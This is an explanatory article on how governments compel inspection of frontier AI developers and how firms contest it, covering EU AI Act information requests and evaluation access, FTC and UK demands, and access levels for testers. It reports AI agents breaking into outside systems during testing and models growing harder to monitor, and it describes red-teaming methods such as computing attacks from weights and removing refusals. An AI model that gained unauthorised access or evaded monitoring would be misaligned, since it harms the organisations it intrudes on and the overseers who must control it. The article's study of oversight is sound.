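# Compelled government inspection of AI systems and how firms contest it

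## What compelled inspection is and what there is to inspect

Compelled inspection is the use of legal authority, called an inspection power, to make a firm reveal or open something to government officials, with a penalty if it refuses. It has long been used in banking, medicines and competition law. In the 2020s governments began to extend it to companies that develop artificial intelligence, above all to frontier developers, which train the most capable models of their time. Two arrangements from 2026 show how much difference an inspection power makes.

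In November 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce agreed with OpenAI to send staff into the company for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff get access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only in-house. They may read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers) and review selected safety tests. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests. OpenAI can also request redactions to the report, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on in-house models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything," and OpenAI would have faced no penalty for refusing.

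The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission compel inspection of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products. The Commission supervises these models through a unit called the AI Office. Under the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), an order for access names the technical means and the deadline. The order can cover source code, the model's internal numbers and the machines that host it, up to "all levels of access granted to employees". Transluce says it has nothing comparable to employee-level access. The Commission appoints the testers, and the firm can only submit reasoned observations about their fitness. The Commission may also tell the firm to switch off logging that would record what the testers did. A firm that fails to open its model risks a fine of up to 3% of its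 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101 of the Act, European Commission online edition).

### Four kinds of power

Inspection powers come in four kinds, and a regulator may hold one without the rest.

A *production demand* is an order to hand over documents, data or written answers. Article 91 of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, lets officials ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to keep and for any other information they need to judge whether it complies. The lawyer Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The firm itself searches for the material, and officials receive only what they thought to ask for. Their main protection against a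 misleading answer is that the firm can be fined for giving one.

*Evaluation access* lets officials, or experts they appoint, test a model themselves. The EU order described above is an example, based on Article 92 of the AI Act (European Commission edition). The AI Office can use Article 92 when documents are not enough to determine whether a firm complies, or to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models.

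An *entry power* lets officials go onto a firm's premises, examine or copy what is there and question staff. Competition authorities use such powers in what lawyers call dawn raids. Officials who arrive unannounced see the files before anyone has had time to sort them.

*Standing supervision*, such as bank supervision, is continuous oversight by officials who need neither an incident nor a suspicion of wrongdoing to inspect a firm. A supervisor may send the same demands and visit the same offices as an investigator, but does so routinely, so a visit does not imply an accusation.

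Several other practices give outsiders information about AI models, and news coverage often confuses them with inspection. Voluntary testing, for example, can go quite deep. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), an announcement by Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models, describes sending six people into OpenAI for four months. They will examine models during training and internal deployment, which means a developer's use of a model within the company, whether or not the model is ever released. This access may exceed what some regulators could get, but it depends on a contract that OpenAI can decline to renew.

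Firms write their own transparency reports, such as the "system card" that developers publish with a new model. Some laws require firms to publish one, but the report gives officials the same information as everyone else, and they need further power to check it.

Private audits come closer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for rigorous checks by independent outsiders who see non-public information and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Six companies promised the White House something similar in a September 2026 accord (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary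 and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. They also carry no penalty.

Discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties to a lawsuit, is compulsory because a judge can punish a party that withholds documents. It differs from government inspection in that the litigants conduct it and it covers only evidence relevant to their dispute. The difference is smaller when a government is suing, because officials can then obtain internal documents under a court's authority without an inspection statute.

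### What an AI developer holds

An inspector at a frontier AI developer could ask for many kinds of information. Brundage and colleagues list 37, from routing algorithms to board minutes and casual conversations with employees. Most of these fall into eight broad categories.

*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. *Source code* is the human-readable text of the programs that train, run and monitor the model. An expert can work out what ordinary software will do by reading its source code, but would learn much less from an AI model's code, because the model's behaviour depends mostly on the weights, which nobody can read like a text.

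| What the developer holds | What it reveals | How easily it copies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model can do, including abilities that its safeguards normally suppress | Very easily: a trillion weights at two bytes each come to two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive |
| Source code | How the firm trains, runs and monitors the model | Very easily: it is text, and takes up far less space than the weights |
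| Training data | Where the model's knowledge and faults came from, and whose work the firm used | Slowly in full, because of its bulk, though samples copy in moments |
| Test results | What the firm knew about a model's dangers, and when | Easily, and a copy may include the very prompts that drew out dangerous answers |
| Usage logs | What people did with the model, and what the model did on its own | Extracts copy easily and can carry users' private data with them |
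| Internal messages | What worried staff, and who overruled them | Easily: a mailbox exports as a file |
| Computing infrastructure | How much computing a training run took, and where copies of the model run | Not at all: officials must visit it or log in, though its records copy easily |
| Staff knowledge | What nobody wrote down, and where else to look | Not as a file, though a listener can carry a training method away in their head |

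In its *Call for participants* for a January 2027 workshop, the European Commission's AI Office asks whether outside evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, logs of internal deployment, monitoring systems and incident records. It also suggests advance notice of new training methods, which would give evaluators something to examine before the model is finished.

The material that is easiest to copy is not always the most useful to an inspector. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) ranks technical information as the most sensitive and recommends a clean room, time limits and session monitoring for anyone who handles it. Operational information, which calls for interviews and supervised review of communications, ranks a step lower, and procedural documents rank lower still. An official can therefore probably find out whether a firm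 followed its own safety rules from messages, minutes and interviews, without access to the weights. Avoiding such access is harder when the official wants to know what the model itself can do.

### Black-box and white-box access

The usual terms for access describe how much of a model a tester can see. With black-box access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the tester examine the model's weights and internal workings.

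*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what testers can learn from deeper access to a model. A tester with the weights can calculate which change to a prompt pushes the model furthest toward a forbidden answer, instead of searching by trial and error. White-box testers can also trace the internal mechanisms behind a behaviour, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide. Black-box results are also less reliable when the developer knows what the tests are, because it can adjust the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying fault.

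There is still a respectable case for black-box access, the simpler method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an audit and points out that it yields concrete evidence about how the actual system behaves. The paper also notes that stronger access, besides taking more resources, brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

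That drawback may be partly avoidable. Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, which lets testers run any analysis that full white-box access allows but not take a copy of the weights. It is unclear how well this would work on a frontier model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) reported that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box methods on closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The methods' good results came from models with public weights.

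Definitions of white-box access vary slightly. Brundage and colleagues include training data, while Casper and colleagues put data, documentation and the firm's own test findings in a separate class called "outside-the-box" access. The narrower definition is more useful in law because a regulator may have a right to inspect the model but not the documents, or the reverse. Inspecting the weights also won't reveal what the firm's own testers found, so officials have to demand the records or find someone willing to tell them.

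### Why officials want to look, and what can go wrong

The basic reason for inspection is that a developer knows far more about its models than outsiders do, chooses what to report, and benefits from a favorable report. Even an honest firm might run twenty tests and publish only the twelve it finds most informative, which is a reasonable choice but leaves outsiders unable to tell what the other eight showed. Brundage and colleagues make the same complaint about assessments that rely on public information, because readers cannot know whether someone softened or withheld negative findings.

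The most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act rest on providers' own declarations, according to an open letter to EU leaders summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing use and test results.

Timing also makes inspection difficult, because outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it promotes itself as the kind of evaluator it recommends, but a test of the final model still reveals little about what earlier versions did inside the company.

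Voluntary access has already brought some information to light, for example through a November 2026 outside assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites that assessment and describes the limits of OpenAI's newer programme. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. More than a hundred researchers and practitioners have signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.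 These conditions are sensible, but a developer that dislikes them can refuse them.

An inspector can leak what he sees, demand more than the task needs, or use the visit to punish a firm the government dislikes. To guard against leaks, the EU's rules require a check of each outside expert's security arrangements before appointment. Brundage and colleagues argue that private auditors spread authority more widely than direct government audits and make politically motivated investigations less likely. Their argument should be discounted somewhat because several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would get such auditing work, but a firm that has quarrelled with its government will still find the risk of political punishment plausible.

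Firms raise more specific versions of this worry. They say inspection endangers trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. They also say each additional person or machine with access to the weights gives thieves and hostile states another way to obtain them. Some dispute extraterritorial reach, the application of one country's law to firms or conduct in another, including any claim over models they have never released. Some argue that forced searches and disclosures violate constitutional or fundamental rights, which companies hold as well as people.

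## Demands for documents and answers

A production demand takes the least effort of any inspection power to use, because one office can send the same letter to thirty companies and the companies do the searching. The letter cites the law that authorizes it, lists what the firm must hand over and sets a deadline. The firm marks what it considers confidential, usually asks for more time, and often disputes how widely it has to search before it answers or refuses.

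In the EU, a regulator can itself fine a firm that refuses its demand for documents or answers. In the United States, an agency generally has to ask a court to enforce its demand, so a firm that ignores the demand risks little until a judge orders it to comply.

### How a request under Article 91 works

A provider should already have most of the documents that Article 91 of the AI Act mentions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties on testing, risk reduction, serious incidents and cybersecurity, and the Commission can also ask for the related records.

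A firm can object that a question goes beyond what the Commission needs to judge compliance. This objection will probably fail for most safety questions because the duties on systemic risk are so broad.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting documents or information. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can ask the Commission to send a request. Article 91, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A firm's lawyers may reply for it, but the firm remains fully responsible for their answers.

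The Act sets no standard deadline for replies. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, a provider can ask for an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation. Providers send replies electronically, with a certified signature. If a file won't open or contains malware, the Commission treats it as never received, but must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem.

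Article 91 has no exemption for trade secrets. A claim of confidentiality can limit who else sees a document, but it doesn't entitle the firm to withhold it from the Commission.

### Simple requests and binding decisions

The AI Office titled its first letters "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. To force an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision, and it can then impose a penalty for each day the company does not answer.

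The AI Act does not draw this distinction clearly. Article 91 mentions only a "request", and the warning it requires is about bad answers, as with a simple request in competition law. But Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a provider that "failed to comply with a request", and it does not mention a prior decision. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request "is finable on its own".

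In practice, the Commission seems to give providers a second chance. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an August 2026 interview with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission can send a second request if a provider leaves the first unanswered, and a provider that ignores the second risks a fine. Article 101 does not guarantee a second request, so a firm that ignores the first is relying on the Commission to send another. If the Commission ever fines a firm that ignored only one request, the courts may have to decide whether it was entitled to do so.

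### What a refusal can cost in the EU

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap is the same whether a firm ignores a request, gives a false answer, refuses to open its model or breaches the Act's substantive duties. The Act's lower cap of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover applies to misleading answers to national authorities, not to fines under Article 101.

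The Commission could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million. For firms with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. A start-up with sales of €30 million could in theory be fined half that amount for a bad answer, although the Commission has to keep the fine proportionate to the gravity and duration of the offence. Article 101 covers negligence as well as intent, so a firm can be fined even if it did not lie.

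It is less clear whether the Commission can also impose daily penalties. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, but it grants only a power to fine. Without daily penalties, a very rich firm could pay one fine and continue to withhold its documents, though it would risk a further request and a further fine.

Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The provider can ask to see the file only at this stage. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years from the offence to act, but each new request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court.

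Critics of this model can fairly complain that one institution asks the questions, decides whether the answers are good enough and sets the fine. The Court's review is thorough, but it comes only after the firm has handed over its documents or taken the risk of refusing. The argument for the model is that a regulator that had to sue for every missing file would spend its time in litigation, and developers would have a strong incentive to withhold files and let that happen.

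### The first requests

Before 2 August 2026, the Commission could ask AI developers for information but could not fine them for refusing. According to The Next Web, Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model with the EU only in June, after months of requests. Virkkunen promised that from August requests for information "will become mandatory", Pisonero Hernández reports for the news service Agence Europe.

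The first formal requests went out on 24 August in two sets. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about security and safety. Separately, more than 30 AI companies received questions about copyright. Later news reports tend to treat the two sets as one.

On security, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission mainly wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked about physical protection of the infrastructure. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she told the scientific panel on 9 October that the Commission was also asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

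The Commission also asked what access developers give to outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' safety recommendations. These questions let officials learn about voluntary testing without taking part in it. If a developer released a model without a fix that an evaluator had recommended, its answer should disclose that. Other questions covered how developers monitor the use of a model after release.

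The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not replied to informal questions about copyright. These cases are easier to judge because anyone can see whether a company has published the summary. For the security questions, officials must decide from a letter whether a described safeguard is good enough, which is much harder.

The Commission did not name the recipients, but Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) places them in the United States, Europe and Asia. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the letters as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

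Mätzler, who saw the change from the providers' side, describes the earlier approach as very cooperative. He says the AI Office now expects providers to have prepared, including by working out whether their model carries systemic risk. Providers whose models carry that risk received additional questions.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented use of Article 91 concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which the August round may have passed over. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. Virkkunen told Euractiv in August that the security requests had not gone to every provider, because the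 Commission was already in close dialogue with some.

OpenAI and Anthropic both handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October. *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed in an interview that month that the Commission had demanded information from both companies, and said that several Chinese firms had also received binding requests.

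The Commission has not published its reasons for finding the voluntary documents inadequate, but its later questions give some idea of what it was missing. According to Uuk, the Commission asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Four months after the first disclosures, the Commission still needed to ask how many incidents had happened, which is a fair argument for having the power to demand an answer.

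In early December a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, writes that officials were preparing formal proceedings against both companies, and that these could open that month or in January. Some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents that occurred during testing. The companies replied anyway, but answering a request does not concede that the Act applies.

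### The American way: ask, then go to court

The United States has no AI-specific counterpart to Article 91. The main federal demands have come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The FTC usually issues a civil investigative demand, a kind of administrative subpoena that doesn't need a judge's approval and can call for documents, written answers and sworn testimony.

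The recipient's lawyers must first discuss the demand with FTC staff, and much of the narrowing happens in these talks. Staff may agree to drop a category of documents, or let the company search fewer employees' mailboxes or deliver material in batches. If talks fail, the company can petition the agency's commissioners to withdraw or limit the demand, but the petition normally becomes public, so a company that wants to keep an investigation quiet has a reason to settle. If the company still refuses, the FTC asks a federal court to order it to comply. The legal test the court applies favours the agency, and a company that disobeys the order is in contempt.

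The FTC used this power on OpenAI in 2023, and The Washington Post published the 20-page demand that July. Among other things, the agency asked how OpenAI dealt with ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and asked about a bug that had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details.

In September 2025 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI about their companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or confidant. It asked how the companies test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from users' attention. The FTC issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. A company that fails to report faces a penalty of several hundred dollars a day, starting 30 days after a notice of default. That amount is trivial for a company of Alphabet's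 size, so the pressure to comply comes mainly from the possibility of a court order and from not wanting to antagonize the FTC.

On 14 October 2026, the FTC made its largest known demands on frontier developers. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that OpenAI and Anthropic each received a civil investigative demand of more than 50 pages. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. It also planned to send demands to other AI organisations later and to compel top AI executives to testify.

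The request for marketing materials fits the FTC's mandate. The agency has no general authority over AI safety, so an escaped AI agent matters to it mainly if the company misled consumers about its safeguards or treated them unfairly. Officials therefore compare the company's public statements with its own records. This can bring out the same incident files that the EU wants, but it works badly if the company has made no promises about a danger and no consumer has been hurt yet.

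Firms can also object to the timing of the demands. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, and Curi describes the demands as one of several steps by the administration to show that it will be firm with AI companies. A company that has quarrelled with the White House may reasonably question how far consumer protection explains a 50-page demand. Firms have some protection because the FTC cannot force them to comply without approval from a judge, who is independent of the administration.

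State attorneys general enforce their states' consumer laws and can demand documents before they sue. In August 2025 the attorney general of Texas sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI over chatbots that he said might be misleadingly presented as mental health tools. California's Government Code allows state officials to subpoena records during an investigation and ask a state court to enforce the subpoena.

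Such demands let a state find out whether it has a case. Once it sues, it gathers evidence through discovery instead, and a judge is involved from the start. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the FTC's demands, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. California filed its own suit against OpenAI in November 2026. A developer can thus face overlapping demands from the FTC and several states about the same events, which is expensive, and its replies must all be consistent.

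### The British information notice

The UK's Information Commissioner enforces data protection law, which covers AI products when they use personal data. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can send a company an information notice requiring it to provide information. The company can appeal to a tribunal, and it need not answer while the appeal is pending unless the matter is urgent. If a company ignores a valid notice, the Commissioner can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, much as EU regulators can impose their own fines. The Commissioner can also ask a court to order an answer, which is the route American agencies depend on. Knowingly giving a false answer is a crime.

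The Commissioner's best-known AI case was about a single document, the written assessment of privacy risks that the law required Snap to make for its chatbot, My AI. Snap added the chatbot in 2023 to its messaging app, Snapchat, which many teenagers use. In October 2023 the Commissioner issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap had not properly assessed the risks, especially to children aged 13 to 17. Snap revised its assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without a fine.

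Snap had to think harder about its young users. But the Commissioner asked whether the company had adequately assessed the risks, and a chatbot can still give a child terrible advice if its risks have been assessed well.

### What documents cannot show

Firms prepare written answers specifically for the regulator. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to set up clear ownership, escalation, legal review and accuracy checks for formal requests. This is sound advice, given the fines, and it probably makes the answers more accurate, but it also makes them less likely to contain anything the question didn't strictly require. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaint channel, which may help it learn what to ask for.

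Some of the most important facts may not be in any document. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that safety depends on choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that the Act does not compel providers to disclose these as decisions. The Commission could still ask about them under Article 91 when it needs the answer to assess compliance, but it would get an explanation written after the fact unless someone had taken minutes at the time. Such choices can affect even a simple count. If the Commission asks how many incidents there were, the developer's answer depends on what it considers an incident.

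Regulators also need staff to assess the answers. Pisonero Hernández reports that about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety earlier in 2026. They have to judge technical replies from companies that employ thousands.

Documents are also a poor guide to whether a safeguard works, because they show officials only what the firm believes. Anthropic's tests were supposed to keep its models away from real-world systems, and a description of the test setup written the day before would presumably have stated that they did.

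## Testing the model itself: the EU's evaluation power

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission test whether the safeguards on a company's model work by trying to break them, either with its own staff or through experts it appoints. The article leaves the practical questions to an implementing regulation, which is a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission* that officials were already drafting one in December 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the resulting Regulation 2026/1755 entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

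### Before the order

Article 92, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Commission to evaluate a model on only two grounds. The first is to check whether a provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers any general-purpose model, and its condition means that officials will usually demand documents first. The second is to investigate systemic risks, but only in models that carry them. The expected trigger is a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, though the wording allows others, such as an incident in the news. Article 92 does not require officials to request documents before this kind of evaluation, so a company with one of the most capable models can't count on arguing that they should have read its paperwork first.

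Before an evaluation, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Board can advise against the evaluation but can't veto it. The AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. A sensible firm would want this dialogue, because it is the easiest point at which to persuade officials that narrower access would be enough.

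The next step is the request, which must contain much the same details as a request for documents, plus the reasons for it. Under the implementing regulation, the request is a formal decision. The firm can challenge it in the EU courts, but bringing a case does not by itself suspend the order. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), full enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025.

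### What the Commission can ask for

The access provisions in the European Commission's regulation cover the API (application programming interface), which customers' software uses to send prompts to a model. They also cover internal access, source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state while someone is interacting with the model.

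The regulation does not define "system state". The term presumably covers whatever the system holds in memory as it works, such as hidden instructions, the scores that safety filters assign to a conversation, and the model's internal calculations. Changing the state is useful because testers cannot tell from the outside what caused a refusal. If they can switch off a filter halfway through a conversation, they can find out whether the model would have refused without it.

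The regulation also lets the Commission request more access than employees have. For example, if a developer divides its permissions so that no engineer can both alter a model and turn off its monitoring, the Commission could ask for permission to do both.

The decision can set minimum standards for performance, latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how many prompts it can handle in a given time). Providers must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes an appropriate evaluation. Developers commonly limit how many prompts an account can send and suspend accounts that keep asking for forbidden things, which is reasonable with customers but would prevent a proper test of the safeguards.

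The main limit on the Commission is that its access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Officials testing whether a model gives dangerous answers to ordinary customers, for example, would struggle to justify requesting its source code. The regulation sets no maximum or minimum length for an evaluation.

### Who does the testing

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Outside experts will therefore probably do much of the work. The Commission can find them through an open call, pick them from a standing list without a further procedure, or use ordinary public procurement. It can also directly appoint any of the scientific panel's 60 members.

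Experts must be independent of AI providers. The Commission judges this by looking at shared ownership, management, staff and resources, at earlier evaluations the expert has done for it, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these disqualifies an expert automatically.

People who know how to test frontier models have mostly learned by working with the companies that make them, which can create conflicts of interest. The European Commission's list of panel members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, the group that is sending evaluators into OpenAI. The Commission could hardly defend sending him to test an OpenAI model. The regulation leaves the Commission to decide the harder question of whether it could send him to test a competitor's model.

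A provider that distrusts an expert can submit reasoned observations, but only about whether the expert meets the Act's criteria. The Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert does not. This is a high bar, and even a firm that clears it has no right to a replacement. Nor does the regulation pause the evaluation while the Commission considers the complaint. (The clause on ending appointments also cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, a slip that some lawyer will no doubt try to use.)

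### What the consultation changed

The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet firms, responded in detail in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) sets out the requests of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks. PPC Land also describes comments from AI & Partners, a Dutch business association.

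| Point | March draft | Requests | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Up to all levels that employees have | CCIA Europe: API access preferred, model access only as a last resort | Access must suit the objectives; employee level expressly not a ceiling |
| Objections to experts | No formal right | CCIA Europe: a right to object on objective grounds | Reasoned observations |
| Experts' interests | No required declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | A declaration of interest |
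| Interim measures | Only before proceedings open | CCIA Europe: delete them; Uuk: allow them later too | Only before proceedings open |
| Reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Publication of results | No duty | Uuk: a redacted summary | No duty |

Industry did better on procedure than on access. AI & Partners had complained that employee-level access was an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard", since companies set staff permissions differently. It wanted to limit the Commission to access that was "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". The final text ties access to the objectives, but uses the looser word "appropriate". It also lets the Commission go beyond employee-level access, which makes the standard less dependent on the provider, but presumably not in the way the association wanted.

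CCIA Europe also worried that trade secrets could leak between competing companies if the same expert tested them. The final text partly meets this concern by making previous evaluations for the Commission a factor in judging an expert's independence. But experience of such work can now count against an expert, in a field where few evaluators have it.

The association also wanted experts to be independent of the Commission, and objected to appointing them directly from the scientific panel, because the panel can raise the alert that starts an evaluation. The Commission kept direct appointments. The objection has some merit, since an expert who has warned that a model is dangerous has a reputation to protect when testing it. The Commission can address this by leaving whoever raised an alert out of the resulting evaluation, without excluding the other members. At least one panel member also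 has a role at the Commission. Alessandro Abate is the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser and supports its work on model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Uuk's proposal on conflicts of interest was lenient for a safety group. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. Uuk proposed no such restriction on past ties to AI developers until August 2028, so that technical staff could move from companies into evaluation. Stricter rules would apply after that. He also wanted to ban experts from joining a developer for 12 months after an appointment, to stop them from writing favourable reports on future employers. The final regulation contains no such ban. It lets the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence is in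 serious doubt, but Uuk had wanted dismissal to be compulsory.

He also asked for access to two versions of each model, one with its safeguards and one without, since refusals can hide a dangerous ability. The final text does not mention a version without safeguards. The Commission could probably still ask for one, because the text's list of types of access is open-ended. Experts with the weights could also train the refusals away themselves. An explicit rule would have avoided a dispute, since a firm that objects will argue that no such version is on the market.

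### Interim measures

The Commission can order interim measures against a provider, including keeping its model off the EU market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a *prima facie* finding (one the evidence supports at first sight) that the provider has broken the Act.

CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no authority to write this rule, because the AI Act and the EU's market surveillance law allow such measures only for AI systems (finished products), not for the general-purpose models inside them. An implementing regulation can't add powers to the law it implements. The association also objected that providers would have no right to be heard first, and that removing one model could disrupt many products built on it.

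Uuk replies to such objections that faults in a general-purpose model spread quickly through the products built on it, so the Commission must be able to act fast. That is a good reason to have the power, but it doesn't show that the Act grants it. The regulation rests on two provisions of the Act that authorise detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines, and a ban on selling a model seems to go further than that. The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 93 already lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the interim measure only brings forward something the Act allows. Neither side would obviously win, and the first firm to receive such an order will almost certainly sue.

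### An invented example

Suppose a company called Norhaven sells a model with systemic risk in the EU and has a worldwide turnover of €4 billion. University researchers report that, with enough attempts, they can get the model to write working attack code. The AI Office requests information from Norhaven under Article 91. Norhaven replies that its own testers got past the safeguards in 24 of 2,000 attempts (1.2%) and that it has since fixed the faults. But the testers used a fixed list of prompts, and a real attacker would keep changing them.

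The AI Office decides that this is not enough, consults the Board and adopts a decision. It could ask for:

- API access that handles 50,000 prompts a day, with no account suspensions
- the ability to turn the safety filters on and off and see their scores
- the model as it was before Norhaven trained it to refuse
- use of the weights on Norhaven's own machines, so that experts can calculate attacks and retrain the model

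The throughput figure matters because a customer limit could decide the result of a test. If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it work at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an attack that works once in 10,000 attempts, testers who can send only 5,000 prompts have about a 39% chance of seeing it work, and those who can send 50,000 have about a 99% chance.

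Norhaven could comply or ask for more time. It could submit observations about an expert who recently consulted for a competitor. Its lawyers might argue that API access would be enough to answer the Commission's question, so access to the weights is inappropriate. They could also ask a court to annul the decision and suspend it in the meantime.

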